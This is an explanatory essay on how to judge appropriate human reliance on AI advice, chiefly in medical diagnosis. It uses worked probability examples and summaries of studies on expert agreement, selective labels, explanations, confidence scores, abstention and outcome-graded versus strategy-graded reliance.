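Expert opinions can reveal something about accuracy even if nobody ever learns the right answers. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *h* and an AI system does so with probability *a*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is. They agree if both are right, which has probability *ha*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer. So:

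*probability of agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)*

Now suppose three judges are equally good, and each pair agrees 82% of the time. If each judge is right with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82, so *p* is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the judges do better than chance, we can conclude without checking any of their answers that each is right 90% of the time.

The judges don't have to be equally accurate. If two of them agree with each other 82% of the time, and each agrees with a third 66% of the time, the first two are 90% accurate and the third is 70% accurate. But there have to be at least three judges, because two who agree 82% of the time could both be 90% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time.

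*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a general version for medical records in which several observers answer the same question about a patient. The algorithm can start from a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority opinion, and estimate how often each observer differs from it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It produces an error rate for each observer and a probability for each answer.

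Hui and Walter published a related method for diagnostic tests in 1980. It needs only two tests, but doctors have to use both on two groups of patients with different rates of disease. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the rate of disease in each group. The combinations of positive and negative results give three independent figures per group, which is just enough to solve for all six. The method assumes that each test works equally well in both groups.

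### When judges share their errors

All of these calculations assume that experts' errors are independent, and often they are not. Suppose 10% of nodules have a misleading feature that fools all three judges, and on the other 90% the judges make independent errors and are right 90% of the time. Their real accuracy is 81%. But because they always agree on the misleading nodules, each pair agrees 83.8% of the time overall, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. That is slightly higher than the 90% they would achieve if the feature never fooled them.

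Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If half the cases are obvious and the judges can only guess at the rest, they are right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%. *Deep Learning from Crowds* mentions a later extension of Dawid and Skene's method that also estimates how difficult each case is, which should help. It would not help much with the misleading nodules, because judges who all make the same mistake agree with each other, as they do when a case is easy.

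An extreme example is two doctors who call every nodule benign. They always agree, so the formula gives them perfect accuracy. Their actual accuracy is at least 95%, because at least 95% of nodules are benign, but they miss every cancer.

An AI system that learned from radiologists' labels has probably learned some of their mistakes too. If a radiologist with the same training as those radiologists then agrees with the system, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A biopsy would be stronger confirmation because its errors are much more likely to be different.

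### What a disagreement means

Suppose the AI system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70% of the time, again with independent errors. In 100 cases they are both right in 63 and both wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, where exactly one of them has to be right. The system is right in 27 of these and the doctor in 7, so the system is right in 79% of their disagreements. In general:

*probability that the AI is right, given a disagreement = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]*

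The doctor's dissent lowers the system's chance of being right from 90% to 79%, which is a reason for more caution but not for siding with the doctor. If the doctor had agreed, the chance would have risen to about 95%. A second dissenting doctor of the same ability would lower it to 62%, and a third to 41%, if all three judged independently. A single dissenting doctor as accurate as the system would lower it to 50%. Whether a 21% chance of error justifies a biopsy depends on the drawbacks of testing and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

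The 79% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement. Suppose that 5% of nodules are cancer and that the accuracies of 90% and 70% hold for benign and malignant nodules alike. When the AI says "benign" and the doctor says "cancer", the AI is right about 99% of the time. When the AI says "cancer" and the doctor says "benign", the AI is right only 17% of the time, mainly because cancer is rare. A hospital that told its doctors to side with the AI in every disagreement would therefore be giving them very bad advice for the second kind.

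The weight a dissent deserves also depends on the reason for it. A doctor who disagrees because of an old scan that the system never received should count for more than a doctor who is equally accurate on average but only reads the image differently.

It is no longer safe to assume that the human is the better judge. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of an AI system that decides step by step what to ask a patient and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These were simulations and did not establish patient outcomes (EconoTimes,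 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). General physicians would also normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist.

These cases have many possible diagnoses, so the AI and the physician can both be wrong in different ways. If their errors are independent and they never make the same wrong diagnosis, then when they disagree on the hardest cases, the AI is right 76% of the time, the physician 9%, and neither 16% (figures are rounded). But a case that confuses one probably confuses the other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the share of disagreements in which neither is right is then higher. A physician who disagrees with this system on such cases is usually wrong, but the disagreement can still be a good reason to look for a third diagnosis.

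### Choosing whom to ask

A hospital with several experts can choose which of them to consult. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (*Doubting AI Predictions*, 2022) propose consulting one who is likely to disagree with the AI system, so that the decision-maker hears the case against its recommendation.

They compare two ways of finding that expert. The simpler one trains a separate model on each expert's past judgments, predicts what each would say about the new case, and picks the expert whose predicted answer is furthest from the system's. The other needs less data per expert. It trains a single model on everyone's judgments and calculates, for each expert, how the model's prediction would change if that expert's past judgments counted slightly more. It then picks the expert who would move the prediction furthest in the opposite direction. Either method can also show that no one is likely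 to object, in which case there is no need to ask.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 cases in which six physicians had rated the quality of images from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The physicians disagreed with one another on about two-thirds of the cases. On these, the single model picked someone who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the separate models. The difference is about five cases, too small to settle which method is better. The single model also spread the requests, and so the work, more evenly among the physicians.

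An expert who disagrees with the system may still be wrong. Someone who calls nearly every nodule suspicious is easy to choose as a dissenter when the system says "benign", but their objection would carry almost no information because they would have objected to almost any benign result. The disagreement formula would give the objection too much weight because it assumes that the expert was not chosen for being likely to object. Such an expert can still offer a reason that the doctor can check, such as a shadow on the scan that the system may have misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether their method leads to better decisions, and they say that studies with people are still needed.

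### How much past results can tell

Suppose a hospital has confirmed the diagnoses of 1,000 earlier patients and the AI system was right about 800 of them. If those patients are a random sample, the standard error of the 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the system's accuracy on such patients is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. With only 100 patients, the margin would be about 8 points either way.

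The margin is wider for the measures doctors care about most, such as sensitivity. If 50 of the 1,000 patients had cancer and the system recognised 40 of them, its sensitivity is also 80%, but the margin is 11 points because sensitivity is calculated from only those 50 patients.

Such a figure is still an average, and a doctor might prefer to know how the system did on patients more like the current one, such as smokers in their sixties with a hazy nodule under 10 millimetres. But the more closely the group matches the patient, the fewer past cases it contains. If the hospital has had 12 such patients and the system was right about 10, its accuracy for that group could be anywhere from a little over 50% to nearly 100%.

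### Changed conditions

Past results also go out of date or come from elsewhere. Staff at the hospital in Lebovitz and colleagues' study were wary of the bone-age tool because its developers had tested it only in their own hospital. Managers there also noticed that developers had trained the brain-tumour tool on clean research images, which look quite different from everyday scans. The conflicting results for the colonoscopy system GI Genius show how much performance can vary from place to place.

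A system's warnings can become less trustworthy in a new place even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system recognises 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of benign nodules, so its overall accuracy is 90% wherever it is used. In a specialist clinic where 30% of nodules are malignant, 79% of its cancer predictions are correct. In a general hospital where 5% are malignant, only 32% are correct. A doctor who moves from the clinic to the hospital and gives the warnings the same weight as before will rely on them far too much.

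A hospital that knows its own rate of cancer can correct for this kind of change fairly easily. A new scanner or an unfamiliar type of patient is harder to correct for, because the system's error rates may also have changed, and the hospital needs new labelled cases to find out.

### Selective labels

A hospital's own records can mislead it too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the AI system flags 100 patients, including 40 of those with cancer. If doctors biopsy only the flagged patients, the records will show 40 cancers found and none missed, even though the system missed 10 of the 50. Those ten will be recorded as misses only if the patients become ill and come back, and someone connects the new diagnosis with the earlier scan.

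More data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 patients, the hospital would have 4,000 confirmed cancers, all flagged by the system. The hospital can find the cancers the system misses only by following up patients the system did not flag.

Courts have the same problem with the defendants whom judges detain. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same risk score and a judge releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) are arrested again. The judge may have detained the other 40 for reasons that are not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If 16 of them would have been arrested again, the rate would have been 28% had all 100 been released. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) cites earlier work in which human decisions appeared to predict outcomes better after researchers corrected for selective labels. A comparison without this correction can therefore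 make people look less accurate than they are, and overstate how much they should rely on the tool. Some field studies are designed to avoid the problem.

A decision can also change the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker who investigates a high-risk family and connects it with help that prevents abuse. The record then shows a family with worrying features and a good outcome. A model trained on such records learns to rate these families as low-risk, although they were safe only because someone intervened. If a social worker later investigates a similar family despite its low score, and the help works again, the good outcome will make the score look correct and the investigation look unnecessary.

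### Proxy labels

Even complete records may measure the wrong thing. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but it can record only whether the police arrest the defendant again. The police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Suppose 40 of 100 released defendants commit new crimes and the police arrest 20 of them. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would appear 100% accurate but miss half of the people who reoffended.

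Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy. Guerdan and colleagues discuss a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. Social workers told researchers that they sometimes override it, partly because they care about whether the child is safe now. If they correctly override a low score to investigate a child who is in danger, but the child never enters foster care, a study that uses foster care placement as its proxy would count the override as under-reliance. An organisation that accepts this result may then pressure its staff to follow the tool.

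The same argument could excuse almost any override, since a social worker who misjudged the case can also say that the tool measures the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues call for ways to tell the two situations apart. One way to start would be to ask people to write down why they are overriding the tool before anyone knows the outcome. If a social worker writes that the child is in danger this week, for example, others can investigate that claim.

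Some overrides reflect a value judgment rather than a different prediction. Guerdan and colleagues note that judges often release young defendants whom risk tools score as high-risk, because they consider young people less culpable. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to be arrested again and still think that detention would be unjust. Better data on arrests, or even on crimes, could not show that the judge was wrong.

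## Can the AI system's own explanation or confidence replace a check?

Biopsies are costly, experts can make the same mistakes as the system, and past results describe groups rather than individual patients. At almost no cost, the AI system can also explain its answer, state its confidence, or decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. An explanation can replace a check only if the person can see from it that the answer is right. Confidence scores and refusals mostly help people choose which cases to check.

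### Explanations that prove the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. In their maze example, the user can check a path drawn by the system, but if the system only names an exit, the user has to trust it or solve the maze alone.

Suppose the system finds the right exit in 60 of 100 mazes, and the user would find it in 80. The user can accept the 60 valid paths and solve the other 40 mazes alone, getting 32 of them right if they are no harder than the rest. Together they solve 92, more than either could alone, even though the system is less accurate than the user. Researchers call this complementary performance.

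Fok and Weld compare this to a class of computer science problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. No known method finds such a colouring quickly for every network, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

Most explanations in AI research instead show which parts of the input influenced the system, for example by highlighting words. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks convincing because the highlighted words are positive, but they don't prove that the review is positive. To check the classification, the user has to read the whole review, and then no longer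 needs the system.

Highlighting can work for other questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm, the person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. The lung nodule is more like the film review. An outline on the scan can show the doctor that the software scored the nodule and not a nearby blood vessel, but it doesn't show whether the nodule is cancer.

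An explanation can prove that an answer is correct without describing how the system reached it. In a maze, a valid path shows that the exit is right even if the system found the exit in some other way. A complete list of a model's internal numbers would describe its workings exactly but be useless to a doctor with a patient waiting.

### Partial and one-sided checks

Many explanations fall between the maze and the film review. A path that covers nine-tenths of the route to the exit still saves the user most of the search. Other explanations allow a check in only one direction. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the user knows the path is wrong, but another path may still lead to the same exit.

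If the software bases a cancer diagnosis on a smudge outside the lung in a scan, the doctor has good reason to distrust it. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch. Fok and Weld think such obvious flaws are rare, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible.

How much a user can verify from an explanation also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest, a path to one exit doesn't rule out that another is closer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, though the user would still have to trust that each path is the shortest. When the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, the user can't verify the prediction from any explanation.

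In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman uses decision theory to argue that an explanation computed from the scan and the prediction adds no information for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Doctors are not ideal reasoners, so the explanation may still help them use information they overlooked.

This suggests that Fok and Weld's argument is slightly too strong if only proof counts as verification. A highlight that makes a doctor notice the nodule's irregular edge might reasonably move the doctor's estimate from 30% to 50%, which could change the treatment without proving the AI's prediction correct. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, but if every helpful explanation counts as partial verification, no experiment could prove them wrong.

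Hullman and her co-authors propose a more testable approach: before running an experiment, researchers should calculate how much better an ideal reasoner would do by using the details of each case than by making the same decision every time. If even the ideal reasoner would gain little, the explanation can hardly help, and a disappointing result would reflect the task more than the explanation.

### Evidence from published studies

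Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from published studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification and there was complementary performance, meaning that people working with the system outperformed both the system alone and people alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The other three are unclear. Their explanations did not allow verification and there was complementary performance, but it also occurred when people saw only the system's predictions and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

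This pattern comes from a reading of published studies, not an experiment. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see how each study had turned out. The tasks also differed. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth used mazes, while many of the failures involved predicting things like income or reoffending, where people may have had little chance of improving on the system. A better test would keep the task the same and change only how easy the explanation is to check.

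*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. After some training, they no longer learned whether their answers were correct. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that people accepted.

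In the first experiment, all 340 participants saw the system's answer, and half also saw a drawn path. The path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones. It reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side.

In the second experiment, other participants got the path as written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information as the drawing but took far more effort to follow. People given them accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. Checking was easiest when the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

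In a fourth experiment, people over-relied on the AI less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, an explanation that takes as long to check as solving the problem alone will rarely reduce over-reliance.

These experiments support Fok and Weld's argument that easy checking matters, but the task suited that argument especially well. Whenever the system was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who looked closely enough could find the mistake. When an AI system misreads a lung scan, the image contains no such clear sign of the error.

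### Language models that show their sources or reasoning

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and some also give sources. A source is a promising kind of explanation because the user can open it and see whether it supports the answer.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. Participants agreed with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They then tried the questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. Across both rounds, they gave a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant found by checking sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board.

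In 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. The people who checked may also have been more careful in general, so the pilot can't show that the sources made the difference.

Kim and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in which answers came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. The questions were obscure enough that most people did not know the answers, and half of the model's answers were wrong. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. These results fit the verifiability argument well, since a source gives people something to check and an inconsistency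 gives them a reason to doubt.

A model's written reasoning is harder to classify. Someone who can follow every step can check it, but to anyone else it is only a long, plausible text. Two studies from 2026 show both possibilities.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning on short problems, such as school arithmetic, and asked 50 people to find the faulty step. People located the error 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, 57% of the time when it first set out a plan and then carried it out, and 52% of the time when it was based on a general template.

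People did not prefer the format that worked best. The planned format got slightly more votes than plain text, although it led people to report errors in correct reasoning more often (19% of the time, compared with 8% for plain text). These percentages come from fewer than 50 trials per format, and the formats did not all contain errors on the same problems, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the study shows that people can check a model's reasoning when the problem is not too hard for them and the text is easy to follow.

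Palod and colleagues studied problems that were mostly out of reach. They gave high-school graduates questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
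|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning, which increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People judged 60% of the answers correctly when they saw either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides, and 54% when they saw no explanation. With groups this small, a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

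More importantly, every group did badly. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the best explanations hardly helped people who could not solve the problems. People were also poor judges of when the reasoning had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they rated it as unhelpful.

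The problem remains even though newer models would get many more of the questions in these studies right. As models take on harder questions, fewer users can follow the reasoning, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### What a confidence score adds

Hullman notes that a system can also help more directly, by giving the probability that its answer is right. A confidence score doesn't require the user to follow any reasoning, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated.

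Even if the software's confidence scores match its actual accuracy, on average about one in five nodules it classes as benign with 80% confidence will be malignant, and the score doesn't show which ones.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. For example, two systems might each be right in 80 of 100 cases. The first gives 80% confidence every time, while the second gives 98% in half of the cases and 62% in the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a hospital that can check only 50 cases decide which ones to check. Checking the 50 low-confidence cases would catch 19 of the 20 errors. With the first system, the hospital would have to choose 50 cases at random and would catch about 10 errors.

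In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use such scores. They asked 272 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, while others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time, along with different amounts of information about its reliability. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, unlike most people who use AI predictions at work.

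People working alone were right 78% of the time. Seeing the model's predictions raised this only to 79%, and knowing as well that the model was 80% accurate raised it to just under 80%. People who saw the model's confidence in each prediction were right 82.5% of the time, slightly better than people or the model alone, though the gain over the model was only one case in 40. People who saw how often the model was right about similar people did about as well (81.5%).

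The researchers chose the cases so that the model had high confidence in half of its wrong predictions and low confidence in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, those who also saw the confidence scores followed wrong predictions less often when confidence was low and more often when it was high. Following a high-confidence prediction is usually sensible, so people who use the score well will also follow more of the high-confidence errors. This would do much more harm if the system were often confident and wrong.

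Behzad and colleagues also trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong, but it succeeded only 66% of the time, apparently because many errors looked much like correct predictions. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which predictions with the same score were right. A score can improve decisions if people do better than the system on cases where its confidence is low, but not if they also find those cases difficult.

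A language model's output can also include a confidence level, in words or as a percentage. Palod and colleagues cite research that found these levels are often too high, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge. Users are least able to notice overconfidence on these questions. A hospital or company can correct for it by comparing the confidence levels with known answers, but a person asking a chatbot about a lease can't.

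### When the system declines to answer

If a system can detect that its answer is unreliable, it can withhold the answer. Researchers call this abstention, or selective prediction when a model shows only some of its predictions. However, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that developers mostly train AI systems to respond every time, even when the response is unlikely to be correct.

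Abstention helps only if people do better than the system on the cases it withholds. Take the system that has 98% confidence in 50 of 100 cases and 62% in the rest. If it shows only the 50 high-confidence answers, 49 of them are right. Following the system every time gives 80 correct answers. A user who gets 35 of the 50 withheld cases right without help will have 84, but one who gets only 25 right will have 74.

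Researchers often evaluate abstention with sums like these, using decisions that people made without AI. They assume that when a system stays silent, people decide as if it did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. (Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.)

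The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. This condition can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. In one group, the system showed its predictions for all three conditions. In the other, it withheld unreliable predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

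The table covers only the predictions that the system withheld in the second group, about 89% of which were wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Compared with using no AI, showing clinicians the mostly wrong predictions led to more needless treatment and more missed treatment. Withholding those predictions removed almost all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment, even though clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a missing prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. They may still have read it that way, or the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues warn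 that undertreatment may do these patients more harm than overtreatment.

The increase in missed treatment appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work (13 points, compared with 2 for the others). The groups also differed in age and training, so experience may not be the reason. Clinicians always judged the patients without AI first, so tiredness in the later cases could also explain a little of the difference.

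A larger limitation is that the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. No real system could do this, because the diagnosis is what the clinician is trying to find. It would have to rely on something like its confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and probably withhold more correct ones. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to abstention under unusually favourable conditions, and even then the clinicians did no better than they had without AI.

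### Abstention and later advice

When an AI system gives no advice on one question, that can also affect how people treat its next answer. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this by having 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, usually saw advice from an AI system and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the system had been right.

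The system advised one group on every question but declined to advise the other on two of the middle four. Both groups received advice in the same way on the last two questions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the system recommended.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 who rated themselves highest switched in response to 53% of the later advice if the system had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. The others accepted slightly less advice after abstention (68% compared with 73%), but this difference could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

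Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. When the system gave the first group no advice, it also advised the comparison group to choose the other good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. That might have irritated confident people, although those who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice.

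Acceptance rose even though the advice was no better. Participants had read that the system would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but the researchers had chosen the silent questions at random, so the system's silence was unrelated to the quality of its other answers. All of the later advice was good, so accepting it could not do harm. The self-rated experts might also have followed bad advice more often.

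## How can reliance be judged appropriate before the truth is known?

Even with scores and explanations, the doctor assessing the lung nodule usually has only a probability to go on. The doctor cannot apply the usual definition of appropriate reliance at that point, because it depends on whether the system is right. Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance and propose a "strategy-graded" alternative, under which people rely appropriately if they follow the system when there is good reason to expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise use their own judgment.

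A doctor can apply the second standard before a biopsy, because it requires only an estimate of how often the system and the doctor are each right in cases like this one.

### Objections to grading by outcome

Fok and Weld's first objection to judging reliance by its outcome is that nobody can do so until the outcome is known. They also ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. The choice of doctor was sound, even though the patient has reason to regret the result.

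Their second objection uses the two identical loan applications, one of which ends in default. If a loan officer accepts the AI system's prediction that both applicants will repay, then under the outcome-graded standard one acceptance is appropriate and the other is over-reliance, even though the officer couldn't have told the applications apart. The officer can't learn anything from these judgments either, because treating such applications differently in future would be guesswork.

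Fok and Weld also imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and a system that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, following the system is clearly sensible. If the question is yes-or-no and the person's errors are independent of the system's, the system is wrong in only about one in 67,000 of their disagreements. Anyone who follows the system in that one case has over-relied by the outcome-graded standard. But someone who occasionally overrode the system to avoid that verdict would almost always replace a right answer with a wrong one.

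Another of their examples is less convincing as an argument against outcome grading. An AI system sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether it is right. Avery and Blake both accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. Avery gets 80% of those right and Blake 50%, so Avery ends up with 82% correct overall and Blake with 55%, yet both have practically perfect reliance under outcome grading. Both would also get full marks under strategy grading, so the example mainly shows that relying well on a system is different from being good at the task.

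Outcome grading is still the norm. All three families of definitions that Raees and Papangelis found in their review compare people's decisions with the ground truth. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, applies the same standard "output by output". This makes more sense in law than in the clinic, at least for some outputs. Lawyers can't look up how a judge will rule next year, but they can look up whether a case the system cites exists, and should catch it if it doesn't.

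### Hindsight and the cost of mistakes

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that accuracy in hindsight is a poor measure of a decision. They imagine a doctor diagnosing skin conditions from patients' photographs. One photograph shows features that usually mean melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but occasionally mean psoriasis, which is much less serious. The doctor acts as if it is melanoma, and it turns out to be psoriasis. Judged by the outcome, the doctor was wrong. But melanoma was the more likely diagnosis given the photograph, and a doctor who guessed psoriasis for every such patient would be wrong more often.

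The other reason is that some mistakes are worse than others. If a delay in treating melanoma could be fatal, the doctor may be right to test for it even when psoriasis is more likely. A score that counts only correct diagnoses would penalise this caution.

This second point is also a problem for strategy grading as Fok and Weld define it, because they say the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be right. In the lung nodule example, the system's advice to wait has a 70% chance of being right, so by their rule a doctor who overrides it and operates is under-relying. But with the losses used earlier, surgery has the lower expected loss, so the doctor should operate if waiting and surgery are the only options. Strategy grading therefore has to compare expected losses, because comparing the chances of being right gives the same verdict only when all mistakes are equally bad.

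*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. It shows that accepting can be rational even for someone who is more likely to be right than the AI, because working out an answer takes effort. Suppose the person would be right 70% of the time and the AI 65%, and a right answer is worth £10 more than a wrong one. The person's own answer is then worth 50p more on average, so they do better to accept the AI's if avoiding the effort is worth more than 50p to them. Whether this counts as appropriate depends on whose interests matter. It seems fine for someone choosing a film, but a patient could reasonably object to a doctor who reasons this way about a scan.

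### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a doctor and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question for many patients and disagree about 100 of them, so exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. Sixty of the cases are routine, and the AI is right in 80% of those. The other 40 are unusual, and the AI is right in 30% of those, so the doctor is right in 70%. The doctor can tell a routine case from an unusual one, but can't tell which individual answers are right. All mistakes are equally bad.

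If the doctor always follows the AI, 48 of the routine decisions and 12 of the unusual ones will be correct, for a total of 60. If the doctor never follows it, 40 decisions will be correct. The best policy is to follow the AI in routine cases and override it in unusual ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct decisions.

Even this policy is wrong in 24 of the 100 cases. In 12 routine cases the doctor follows a wrong prediction, which counts as over-reliance under outcome grading. In 12 unusual cases the doctor overrides a correct prediction, which counts as under-reliance. Under strategy grading all 100 decisions are appropriate, because the doctor had no information that would have allowed a better choice.

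Outcome grades can also lead to bad advice. The AI is wrong in 40 of the 100 cases, and a doctor using the best policy accepts 12 of those wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 30%. A manager who sees that figure might tell the doctor to be more sceptical. If the doctor then also overrides the AI in 20 randomly chosen routine cases, the over-reliance rate falls to 20%, but correct decisions fall from 76 to 64.

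The total number of correct decisions is a safer guide. Over enough cases, a better policy usually produces more correct decisions, even though some of its decisions turn out badly. But the total doesn't show whether someone with a low total follows the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

### Separating how much from when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to tell these apart. They point out that the conventional definition can contradict itself. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and a person follows it in 90 of them chosen at random. The person gets 74 right, but would have got 80 right by always following the AI. Of the 26 mistakes, 18 come from accepting wrong answers and only 8 from rejecting right ones. A researcher who counts mistakes would conclude that the main problem is over-reliance,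 even though the person relies on the AI too little.

Their framework separates three roles that one person often combines. A human recommender gives an answer, an AI recommender gives another, and a decision-maker chooses between them. This makes it possible to define how much someone relies on the AI:

*reliance level = probability that the decision-maker follows the AI, given that the AI and the human disagree*

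Cases in which they agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer the decision-maker followed.

Guo and colleagues then compare the real decision-maker with an imaginary rational one, who knows how likely the human and the AI are to be right given everything visible in the case, but doesn't know the answers. The rational decision-maker always chooses the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be any score, so it can penalize some mistakes more than others. In the example, it is the number of correct decisions.

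The framework uses three reference scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or never follow it. In the example it is 60.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker, who can choose case by case. It is 76, with a reliance level of 60%, and Guo and colleagues define this as the appropriate level.
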